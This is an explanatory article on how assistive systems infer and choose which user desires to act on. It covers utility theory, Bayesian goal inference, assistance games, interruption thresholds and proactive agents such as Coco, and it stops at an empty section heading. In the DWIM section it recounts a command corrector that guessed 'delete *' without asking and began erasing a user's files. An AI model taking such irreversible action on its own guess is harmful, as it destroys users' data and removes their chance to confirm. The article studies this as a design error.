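# How assistive systems infer what users want, and which desires they should act on

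## What does it mean for a system to infer a desire?

An assistive system helps a person pursue a goal that the system has partly inferred. Examples include a heating system that learns when a household goes to bed, a care robot that brings a blanket to a shivering patient, a video feed that picks the next clip, and a personal AI agent that drafts a reply before its owner asks for one. Each acts without complete instructions by relying on a user model, a stored or computed description of what the person wants, knows and tends to do.

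Engineers have built systems that infer desires since the 1960s, and philosophers and economists were debating wants long before that. The most common terms are desire, preference, goal and need. People use them almost interchangeably in ordinary talk, but the differences matter once a machine has to detect one of them.

### Desire, preference, goal and need

A desire is a mental state of wanting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) opens with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she feels the urge to, finds the thought of tea pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories focus instead on pleasure, on the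 desired thing seeming good, or on how it draws a person's attention.

The dispute matters to anyone who builds sensors. If a desire is a disposition to act, behaviour is at least the right kind of evidence for it, but if a desire is fundamentally a feeling, a camera in Nora's kitchen records only a side effect. The action theory also has trouble with tics. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but that doesn't mean she wants to. This is one reason the theory includes what the person believes her actions will achieve, and a machine can't observe beliefs any more easily than desires.

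A goal is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about. Many desires never become goals. Janet, another of the encyclopedia's characters, craves a yellow mango, but there are none in the house and she is not willing to go shopping. Getting a mango is therefore not her goal, and someone watching her would see no sign that she wants one.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Wanting tea concerns one thing, while preferring tea to coffee compares two, and someone can have that preference without wanting either drink. A preference also leaves out the reason for the ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A shop that sells her the wood learns her ranking but not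 what she plans to do with it.

A need here means something a person must have to avoid harm, whether or not she wants it. Young children, for example, often don't want the food they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a harder case from the philosopher James Griffin, in which a group of scholars must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment is more plausibly a need, but the scholars want the library extension more. Griffin thought it would be odd to hold that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead. A care robot designed to put needs before wants would face similar conflicts fairly often.

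### From a state of mind to a number

A program that chooses between actions must compare them, and numbers are easy to compare. Engineers therefore replace the desire with a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is for the person. Feeds often use a simpler score instead, such as the predicted chance of a click or the expected minutes of viewing. The program takes the action with the highest number.

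Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to represent the strength of preferences with numbers. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can assign tea the value 1 and water the value 0. To find the value of coffee, we offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives her tea with probability *p* and water otherwise, and vary *p* until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, coffee is worth 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water, but the relative spacing between values is meaningful. A program can multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and add up the results, which lets it choose sensibly between actions when it's unsure what they will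 lead to.

All this requires that the person can rank any two options and that her rankings are transitive: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she must like A at least as much as C. Reasonable people sometimes violate transitivity. Someone who drinks her coffee black might be given a thousand cups, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so any numbers representing her preferences must give neighbours equal values. The first cup must then have the same value as the last, which has 999 grains and which she dislikes, so no set of numbers can represent her preferences.

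Engineers use numbers anyway, since a program must be able to compare options in order to choose, but the numbers leave things out. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone and dropping mental states from economics altogether. Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, but a feed that counts clicks comes close to doing what he proposed. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) find a similar practice in machine learning, where researchers infer a "goal function" from behaviour and then treat it as the person's true desires. Such a function may fit her purchases very well without recording whether the high value on crisps reflects a craving, a habit or a party on Saturday. Lyngs and colleagues think every metric has assumptions about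 human nature, and ultimately about the good life, built into it, but they single out clicks and time spent as clearly worse than the alternatives.

### Estimating wants and choosing among them

Every assistive system estimates what a person wants and selects which of those wants to act on. What the person wants is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish. Selection is a different kind of problem, which arises because people want incompatible things.

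Most of Lyngs and colleagues' paper is a play in which the executives of an imaginary technology company look for a metric that will give users what they really want. One executive brings up users who wish they read more poetry but find themselves watching cat videos. Suppose the company's feed correctly predicts that one such user will watch the next cat video, and has also recorded her statement that she would rather be reading and would like some help with it. If the feed then plays the cat video, its estimate is accurate but its selection is wrong, at least by the standard she supplied.

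Another executive in the play rejects even that. He argues that people have to live with falling short of their ideals, and that designers have no standing to say which desire should prevail. Because he objects only to the choice between desires, he could accept every fact in the user model and still object.

A smoker who keeps trying to quit and failing presents a different problem. Software that assumes people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error, may infer that she truly prefers to smoke. That estimate is wrong because the user model leaves out her wish to quit. Better evidence could correct it, for example if somebody asked her. More evidence of that kind would not settle what to play for the poetry reader, because the feed already has the facts.

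In many systems, engineers choose which desires to act on when they choose what the system is trained to maximise, rather than in a separate step. When they train a feed to maximise minutes watched, for example, they favour whichever desires keep people watching. This choice is easy to overlook because, to the engineers, it looks like a decision about measurement.

### Do What I Mean

Lyngs and colleagues trace the gap between what users do and what they wanted to do back to Warren Teitelman's work in the 1960s, when he built tools for Lisp programmers. One night he was working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters and filled his programs with errors. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), he recalled thinking that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. He saw no reason the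 computer couldn't do the same, and he called the error corrector he built Do What I Mean, or DWIM. He dates its introduction to 1970, though the date in Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* is 1968.

When the Lisp interpreter reached a word with no definition, it called DWIM instead of halting with an error. DWIM compared the word with those that would make sense at that point and computed how far it was from each, allowing for common slips by touch typists, such as doubled or transposed letters. If the nearest word was close enough, DWIM made the correction, printed a notice and carried on. Otherwise it displayed the nearest word and waited for approval. If the programmer didn't respond after a while, DWIM defaulted to yes or no, depending on how close the match was.

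Gabriel and Steele record in *Evolution of Lisp* that partisans of MacLisp, a rival version of the language, thought DWIM was tuned to Warren Teitelman's typing mistakes and nobody else's. They expanded the acronym as "Do What Teitelman Means" and advertised their own system's policy as "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". Gabriel and Steele don't say whether the charge was fair, but one detail in their history suggests it was at least partly right. Teitelman had been using a Model 33 teletype, which had the left parenthesis on the same key as the 8, so DWIM treated a stray 8 as a possible parenthesis typed without the shift key. When keyboards with the parenthesis on the 9 became common, DWIM's maintainers had to change it. Correcting typing mistakes required assumptions about how people make them, and DWIM's were initially based on the equipment Teitelman used.

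Programmers also passed around a story about a harmful wrong guess, recorded in the *DWIM* entry of the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. A colleague typed "delete *$" to clear out his old backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign, but he had none. DWIM printed a message that it was assuming he meant "delete *", which covers every file on the disk, and started deleting them. He stopped it after about half a dozen. The story may well have been embellished, but it describes a specific design error. The program acted on a poor estimate without asking, even though a question would have taken a second and a mistake could have deleted every file on the disk.

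Typing errors are close to the easiest case, because a programmer who sees a proposed correction knows at once whether it is what he meant. Someone whose feed has gradually shifted towards cat videos may not know whether that is what she wanted, or what she would have wanted instead.

### From the keyboard to the bedroom

Mark Weiser, the Xerox PARC researcher who coined the term "ubiquitous computing", wanted computers built into walls, badges and household objects so that people would stop noticing them. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) illustrates the idea with a morning in the life of a woman called Sal. Her restless rolling before she wakes triggers her alarm clock to ask quietly, "Coffee?" She mumbles "Yes", one of the two words the clock recognizes (the other is "no"), and a few minutes later she wakes to the smell of coffee.

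Sixteen years later, two philosophers at the University of Twente, Johnny Hartz Søraker and Philip Brey, retold the scene in an article for *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing*, a journal issue edited by Phillips and Wiegerling (2007). In their version, the bedroom interprets the rolling as an imminent desire for coffee, but they leave out the clock's question. In Weiser's version, the clock estimates what Sal wants and she decides, half asleep, whether to have it. She might want both coffee and another twenty minutes in bed, and the question lets her choose. Without it, the clock would be deciding for her. Yet Weiser's own ideal favors leaving the question out, because people have to notice a machine that asks questions.

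Søraker and Brey discuss ambient intelligence, which combines computers hidden in the surroundings with interfaces that build a profile of each user and adapt to the situation. They distinguish three ways a device can link what a person does to what she wants from it.

In a pre-configured relation, the maker fixes the link. Søraker and Brey's example is the Clapper, a switch that turns the lights on or off when somebody claps in the right way. In a user-configured relation, the user sets the link, as when the owner of a mobile phone records a voice command and assigns it to a function. In a user-adaptive relation, the device observes the person's natural behaviour and infers how it relates to her desires. Their example is Sal's clock, in the version without the question. In 2007 they expected such interfaces to be no more intelligent than a pet, which is now out of date. But today's personal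 AI agents, which learn from conversations and documents as well as from movements, are still user-adaptive in Søraker and Brey's sense.

Inferring a desire differs from following a command in how much the person has done before the device acts. Someone who claps to turn off a lamp with the Clapper, a sound-activated switch, has already worked out that she wants the light off and decided that she wants this more than she wants to finish her chapter. The device only has to tell a clap from other sounds, such as a slammed door. She makes the same decisions before using a recorded voice command, which has the added advantage that she picked the words.

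With a user-adaptive device, as Søraker and Brey describe it, people stop considering what they want and then acting on the device accordingly, and leave the device to infer what they really want. Sal's rolling over in bed, for example, is not a command to the clock. The device has to infer wants from behaviour that may have several explanations. Someone who reaches for a coffee cup may want coffee, or may be afraid that a child will spill it. The device then has to choose which want to act on, because the user hasn't been asked to weigh one against another, as they would have done before clapping. Mistakes are also harder to catch. When the Clapper misses a clap, the lights stay on and its owner claps again. When a user-adaptive device misreads a habit, its owner has no command to compare the result with, and may drink the coffee without noticing the mistake.

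## How does a system calculate what a person wants, and when to help?

A device that responds to a person's behaviour rather than her commands has to estimate what she wants from her movements. The standard method is to list the goals she might have, give each a starting probability, work out how likely her behaviour would be if she had that goal, and combine these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

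### A kettle and three drinks

Suppose a kitchen robot can serve coffee, tea or water, and these drinks are its list of possible goals. It can't infer a goal that isn't on the list, so if someone boils water for a hot-water bottle, the robot will conclude that she wants tea.

Each goal has a prior, which is its probability before the robot has observed anything today. If the woman who lives here had coffee on half of past mornings, tea on 30% and water on 20%, the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

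She now fills the kettle. For each goal, the robot needs a likelihood, which is the probability that she would do this if she had that goal. Suppose she usually makes coffee with a machine, so the probability that she would fill the kettle is 0.2 if she wanted coffee, 0.9 if she wanted tea and 0.1 if she wanted water. These don't have to add up to 1 because each assumes a different goal.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results do add up to 1:

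P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (sum of the same product over all goals)

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Tea | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Tea is now the most probable goal, although she drinks coffee more often. The posterior in the last column becomes the prior for her next action. She would open the tea cupboard with probability 0.8 if she wanted tea and 0.05 if she didn't, so if she opens it, the probability of tea rises to about 0.97.

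### Noisy rationality

Nobody can write out a likelihood for every action in every kitchen. Engineers often calculate likelihoods instead, from the assumption that people mostly do what serves their goals. The usual version is noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often but make random errors:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all available actions gives a probability. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose she wants tea and can either fill the kettle, worth 1 to her, or open the fridge, worth 0. If β is 0, she picks at random and fills the kettle half the time. If β is 1, she fills it 73% of the time, and if β is 3, 95% of the time. As β grows further, the percentage approaches 100%.

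A designer's choice of β therefore determines how much the system infers from one action. If β is 0, the system learns nothing, because every goal predicts the same random behaviour. If β is very high, the system treats mistakes as nearly impossible, so a single slip of the hand can reduce the probability it assigns to the person's real goal to almost zero.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a further problem with high values of β. In their simulation, a robot watched a demonstration on a grid, inferred which areas the demonstrator valued, and then navigated alone. They varied a parameter that plays the same role as β and found that the robot lost the least reward at intermediate settings. At high settings, the robot assumes the demonstrator behaves perfectly. Many different sets of values have the same best path, so the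 robot can't tell which set the demonstrator holds.

The formula treats all errors as random, and so has no place for the systematic ones that people also make.

### Learning values from pairs

The formula needs to know what each option is worth to the person. One way to find out is to record her choices between two options at a time and fit the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(u_A) ÷ (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

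Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of A and B, meaning how much she values each. This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β set to 1. The probability that she picks each option depends only on the gap between the utilities. With no gap, she picks each option half the time. She picks the one she values more 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2.

A program learns the utilities by using the formula in reverse, starting from her choices. If she takes tea over coffee on 73 mornings out of 100, the gap between their utilities is about 1. If she takes coffee over water equally often, that gap is also about 1, and the model predicts she would take tea over water 88% of the time, even if nobody has ever offered her that pair. When there are many options and only a few choices between each pair, the program searches for the set of utilities that makes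 the recorded choices most probable. Developers train language-model assistants on comparisons of this kind.

The method does not separate how much a person cares from how carefully she chooses. A woman with a strong preference who grabs a cup without looking may produce the same 73% as a woman with a slight preference who always thinks before choosing.

### Acting on 69%

Taking the kettle into account, the robot estimates a 69% chance that she wants tea. Whether it should make tea depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the right help is worth 1 to her, the wrong help is worth −3 (she has to pour away the tea, wash up and start again), doing nothing is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.2.

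If the robot makes tea, the expected value is 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × (−3), or about −0.23, so doing nothing would be better. If it asks which drink she wants and then makes it, the value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting on a goal with probability *p* is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is more than 0.8 only when *p* is above 0.95, so the robot should ask until one goal passes that threshold.

That threshold depends heavily on the −3 assigned to a wrong drink. If she didn't much mind a wrong drink, and the value were −0.1 instead of −3, the robot could act without asking at about 0.82. The robot can't learn how much she minds from the kettle observation, so the designer or the woman herself has to supply that value.

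Some questions are also useless. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the system does later. For example, if the robot could only boil water, it would gain nothing by asking whether the water was for tea or coffee.

### Hidden goals

Helping someone usually takes more than one step, and each step can reveal more about their goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) models this as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In the hidden-goal version, a person and an assistant take turns acting, and the assistant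 observes everything except the person's goal. The model also specifies how the person behaves under each goal, which need not be the best way to reach it. The assistant must choose actions that maximise the person's expected total reward, given what she has done so far.

In one example, a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something and has to open a door before entering each room. The assistant can open doors for her. It doesn't know where she is going, but it can gradually infer this from her route.

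Fern and Tadepalli proved that finding the best assistance in such problems is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problems get larger. The result holds even when every action has a predictable effect on the surroundings. But the hard cases in their proof are peculiar, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

They then studied a version in which the person accepts any help that suits her goal and can ignore the rest without penalty. A program that suggests folders when someone saves a file roughly fits this description. Finding the best strategy is just as hard, but a simple strategy limits the number of wrong offers. At each step, the assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the remaining probability. Whenever the person turns an offer down, the remaining goals have at most half the total probability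 they had before. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant can make at most ten wrong offers, since halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. In general, the average number of wrong offers is no greater than the entropy of the prior, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For the three drinks, this limit is about 1.5.

This guarantee is reassuring for folder suggestions, but it covers only the number of wrong offers and assumes they do no harm. Most households would soon stop using a robot that made the wrong drink one and a half times each morning on average.

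### Helping before the goal is clear

An assistant can often help without settling on one goal, because different goals share their first steps. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied this idea to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks while the robot adds its own movements. Earlier systems typically predicted the most likely target and helped more as their confidence in it grew. On a cluttered table, such a system may not be confident enough to help until the robot's hand has nearly reached the target.

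Javdani and colleagues' robot calculates, for each object the person might want, how much effort it would take to reach that object after each possible movement. It weights these estimates by the probability that the person wants each object, then picks the movement with the lowest average effort. If a canteen and a cup both lie ahead, the robot's arm moves forward even when the person is equally likely to want either one.

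The robot calculates the probabilities using Bayes' rule and a version of the noisy-rationality formula in which the chance of a sequence of inputs falls exponentially with its cost. Only the person's joystick inputs count as evidence. If the robot also counted the arm's movements, it would assign a target a higher probability simply because it had moved the arm towards that target.

Ten people with robotics experience used both this system and an older one to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new system (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer the old one, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the old system) to 7 (the new one), where 4 meant no preference. This difference was not statistically significant and the sample was small, but the comments suggest a reason. One participant agreed that the new system was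 a little faster once he had learned it, but disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. Participants who preferred the old system often pushed against the new one's movements.

The researchers' formula penalized distance from the target and departures from the person's command. They had expected people to give up some control in exchange for speed, as in some earlier studies. But control seems to have mattered more to at least some of these participants than the formula allowed, so the robot could have identified the right cup every time without accounting for everything they wanted.

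Javdani and colleagues' robot never acts just to gain information, because its calculation treats the goal as if it will become known after the next step. The robot in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) does seek information, but without asking questions. The paper concerns people with severe motor impairments, who may steer a robot arm with a switch or by sipping and puffing on a tube. These devices control only one or a few directions at a time, so the user has to keep switching between modes.

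The algorithm simulates movement in each direction, calculates how far apart the probabilities of the different goals would end up, and selects the mode in which the user's own movement would reveal the most about their goal. If two cups stand side by side, for example, moving the arm left or right gives much more information about which one the user wants than moving it up or down. In a pilot study with eight people, selecting the mode this way significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it helped more when the controls were more limited and the tasks were harder.

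### Earning a reward without knowing what it is

So far, the machine has only watched while the person pursued her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the two as players in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what produces it. The machine doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for her to have coffee, not to have some itself.

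Since the person gains when the robot understands her, she has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, she can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

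Her best action therefore differs from the one she would choose alone, and a robot that interpreted it as a choice between staples and paperclips would get her preference slightly wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose actions that teach the system quickly. In their grid simulation, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate than demonstrations that collected the most reward.

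Assistance games are difficult to solve because the robot has to plan for every reward the person might have. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. Their method also removes the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, researchers mostly tested these games on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals.

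*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps someone build a house in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. The person knows the design, but the assistant doesn't, and there are more than 10^400 possible designs. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, failed at this. Early in training, its guesses were nearly always wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible moves.

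The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant. They tried two models that assume people maximise reward, one of which approximates noisy rationality. Both predicted real players' actions poorly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Models that imitated recordings of real players predicted their actions much better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning.

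This simulated person needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with help from AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built only about 3%. Human participants then rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others itself.

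The experiment shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about help at home, because each participant had a fixed design to copy and the score counted blocks. Someone still deciding what kind of house she wants has no finished design for the assistant to infer.

### One model for many assistants

In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) argue that shared control, assistance games and several older approaches are restricted versions of a single model. The model consists of a task, a user and an assistant, each with its own internal state. In each round, the user observes part of the situation, updates her state and acts on the task, and then the assistant does the same. The best assistant chooses actions in the way that gives the user the highest expected total reward.

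They apply this to the software that moves a mouse cursor, which few people would think of as an assistant. The user pushes left or right towards a target on the screen, and occasionally pushes the wrong way. A simple assistant multiplies every push by the same amount. A more elaborate one keeps a probability for each target, updates it by Bayes' rule after each push, and moves the cursor to wherever the next push should be most informative. In the model, the two assistants are easy to compare because they differ only in their policy, the rule that connects what they observe to what they do.

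The full model is too hard to solve exactly except in small cases, so designers have to simplify it. Gori and colleagues also acknowledge that it suits well-defined tasks better than open-ended ones, and that two researchers might model the same interaction differently.

They let the assistant pursue a different reward from the user's. For instance, it might give more weight to the long term to make up for her tendency to favour short-term gains. The mathematics works equally well with either reward, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to correct her in this way.

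### When to interrupt

The kettle example assumed that the woman wanted one of three drinks, but an assistant usually doesn't know whether a person wants any help at all. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz gave a rule for this that researchers still use. His program, LookOut, read a user's open email and estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. After making its estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value.

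There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Acting becomes better than doing nothing when the probability that she wants help passes a threshold:

p* = cost of unwanted help ÷ (cost of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

With the kettle's numbers, the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the program can also ask "Shall I?", and does nothing if she says no, there are two thresholds. Asking is worth *p* − 0.2. To choose the option with the highest value, the program should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act when it is higher.

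These thresholds depend on her circumstances. If she is concentrating and the harm from a question is 0.6, the program should ask only between 0.6 and 0.8. If the harm is 0.75 or more, the program should never ask. Unwanted action also does more harm when she is busy, which raises the threshold for acting. Horvitz points out that when she is in a hurry and wants the service, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold.

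LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendars, found that the time increased with the message's length, and set the delay to match. If the program couldn't identify a date, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a day. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It could still be wrong about what the user wanted, but these features made its mistakes less disruptive.

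Gori and colleagues call Horvitz's calculation myopic because it considers only the immediate drawbacks and benefits. Tang and colleagues add the value of waiting, since a silent assistant can keep observing and help later, perhaps with better information. In the kitchen, the robot could ask as soon as the kettle is full, which is worth 0.8. Or it could wait to see whether she opens the tea cupboard, then make tea if she does and ask if she doesn't. With the likelihoods given earlier, the second plan is worth about 0.85. The robot should therefore wait if the delay reduces the value to her by less than 0.05.

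Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit on what the system may consider doing, not as part of this sum, and only consent that the system has verified can change that limit. If a lack of permission merely counted against an action, a large enough expected benefit could always outweigh it. A woman who has accepted tea from the robot every day for a month has given it good evidence that she likes tea, but she hasn't authorised it to order some with her credit card.

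They also identify a problem with learning from experience when to help. An assistant finds out whether a person accepts the help it offers, but if it stays silent, it usually doesn't find out whether she needed any. An assistant that learns only from acceptances will favour moments when people readily accept, and may miss others when they needed help more.

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (Tao An, 2026) surveys this research for always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses, and organises it around the same basic rule: intervene only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. It finds two groups of researchers who hardly cite each other. The first, working between 1999 and 2017, analysed the harm of interruption rigorously, but its software could do little once it had interrupted. The second, working since 2024, has very capable agents but has rediscovered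 the harm of interruption only in fragments.

An thinks the main obstacle now is measurement. Phone health apps can learn when to send a prompt by randomising its timing and checking an agreed short-term outcome. Nobody has a comparable outcome for a general-purpose assistant, so there is no validated reward for training its timing.

Some researchers are trying to build better tests of when a system should help. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which studies AI agents in group chats, related tests typically mark a single correct moment to speak, often in artificial conversations. Its own test keeps the agent's contribution the same and compares the timing with what participants thought. *FLUID* (2026) instead gives each piece of help a window, which opens after the user finishes speaking or at the first sign of need, and closes when the help would no longer be useful. The score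 depends on when in the window the help arrives.

Another approach is to make interruptions less disruptive. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice agent for group conversations that can either speak up or "raise a hand" and wait for permission. When it switched from speaking up to raising a hand, participants' average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, though they thought its timing was about equally appropriate both ways. They always tried the speaking version first, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the agent.

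## How do AI assistants infer wants from conversation, memory and screen activity?

The kitchen robot only had to choose among three drinks its designer had listed, but nobody can list everything a person might want from an assistant that reads her email. Recent assistants therefore use a language model to describe, in ordinary sentences, what she is doing and what she seems to want.

OpenAI introduced its version, agents called dots, on September 29, 2026, to compete with Meta's Muse. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives her dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot works between conversations on its own cloud computer and returns results for her to review. In late October, OpenAI began letting some US subscribers text their dots, which also send updates unprompted. A dot has the same memory in texts as in the app.

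What these agents observe depends largely on what the user connects. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots work with Slack and Microsoft Teams. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) adds that dots and Meta's Muse can access emails, logins and calendar events, and that some agents also report phone notifications. In December, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) described dots as completing tasks on a user's computer without waiting for a request.

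A user's settings determine what her dot may do, but the dot still has to infer what she wants. If its goal is to keep her inbox under control, it has to work out which messages she cares about. OpenAI's release notes list features without explaining how it does this, but several research groups have published detailed designs.

### From screenshots to sentences

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that monitors its user's screen and offers help. It monitors the screen with a multimodal language model, which reads images as well as text. The model can run on the user's own computer, so that her screenshots never leave it.

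Suppose a woman is writing a project report and has left a few "TODO" notes in it. Coco takes frequent screenshots and records her mouse and keyboard actions. Most consecutive screenshots are nearly identical, so Coco keeps the first and last of each batch, plus any that differ enough from the last one it kept.

The model then writes four things about the batch: what she has just done, what she is probably trying to do, a reason for or against offering help, and a yes or no on whether to offer it. The second might read "finish the budget section before sending the report". Coco saves these notes with a timestamp. Every so often, the model reads a series of notes and writes broader statements about her, such as "prefers to check figures herself". Each statement keeps links to the notes that support it. When new evidence arrives, Coco looks up the most similar statements and either revises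 one or adds another.

Before Coco next decides whether to help, it retrieves from memory its latest notes and the statements closest in meaning to what the user is doing. If it decides to help, a second program receives these notes and statements, searches the memory for anything else it needs, and prepares the help, perhaps by drafting a missing paragraph.

Coco writes goals as sentences, so it can infer a goal that nobody thought of in advance. But these sentences don't include the probability needed to apply the rule for acting, asking or waiting, so Coco has to learn from the user's reactions when to say yes to an inferred goal.

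Writing the sentences seems to improve the yes-or-no decision. Shao and colleagues compared the full version with one that produced only the decision, using three models and two training methods. The full version did better in five of the six comparisons.

Coco treats an offer as correct if the user accepts it and as a mistake if she rejects it. This feedback alone could train Coco to stay silent, since an assistant that offers nothing is never rejected. The model therefore also searches its log for times when it stayed silent and she then repeated the same operation, got stuck or turned to an AI for help, and it counts those as mistakes too. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences. Someone who redoes a calculation four times may need help or may just be careful.

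Coco then corrects the decisions it classifies as mistakes. It uses the corrections either to retrain a small add-on to the model or to revise a list of rules in the model's instructions.

### How well Coco learned

Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on recordings of computer tasks. Another language model played four kinds of user and marked when each would want help. The researchers scored the assistant using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if users want most of the help it offers and it offers help most of the times they want it.

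Three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19 before adaptation, largely because they hardly ever offered anything. After each was trained with the method that worked better for it, they scored between 0.35 and 0.48. Giving them the exact user description the simulation used helped less, raising scores to between 0.27 and 0.39.

The gains differed between users. With the model that did best overall, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for a simulated user who wanted a lot of automation, but stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck. The rate of unneeded offers rose from 5% to 25%. Overall accuracy also improved, so the model had not simply learned to offer help more often, but it had learned little about users who mostly prefer to work undisturbed.

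Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work, and the average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of them had received no helpful suggestions on the first day. The rise is encouraging, but the score did not count it as a miss when someone wanted help and never asked for it. The study also had no group using a version that didn't adapt, so part of the rise could have come from people learning what Coco was good for.

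One of the researchers reviewed the rules Coco had written during a week of the researcher's own work. By day two, Coco treated "TODO" on the screen as a cue to help. By day five, it helped when the researcher was filling in a TODO, but not when they were scrolling through the document. By day seven, it distinguished between writing missing text, where the researcher welcomed help, and inserting material they had already checked, which they preferred to do themselves.

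Rules this specific may also be wrong a month later. Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant that keeps adapting may adjust to temporary behaviour or reinforce bad habits. They recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what it has learned.

### Applying a stored preference too widely

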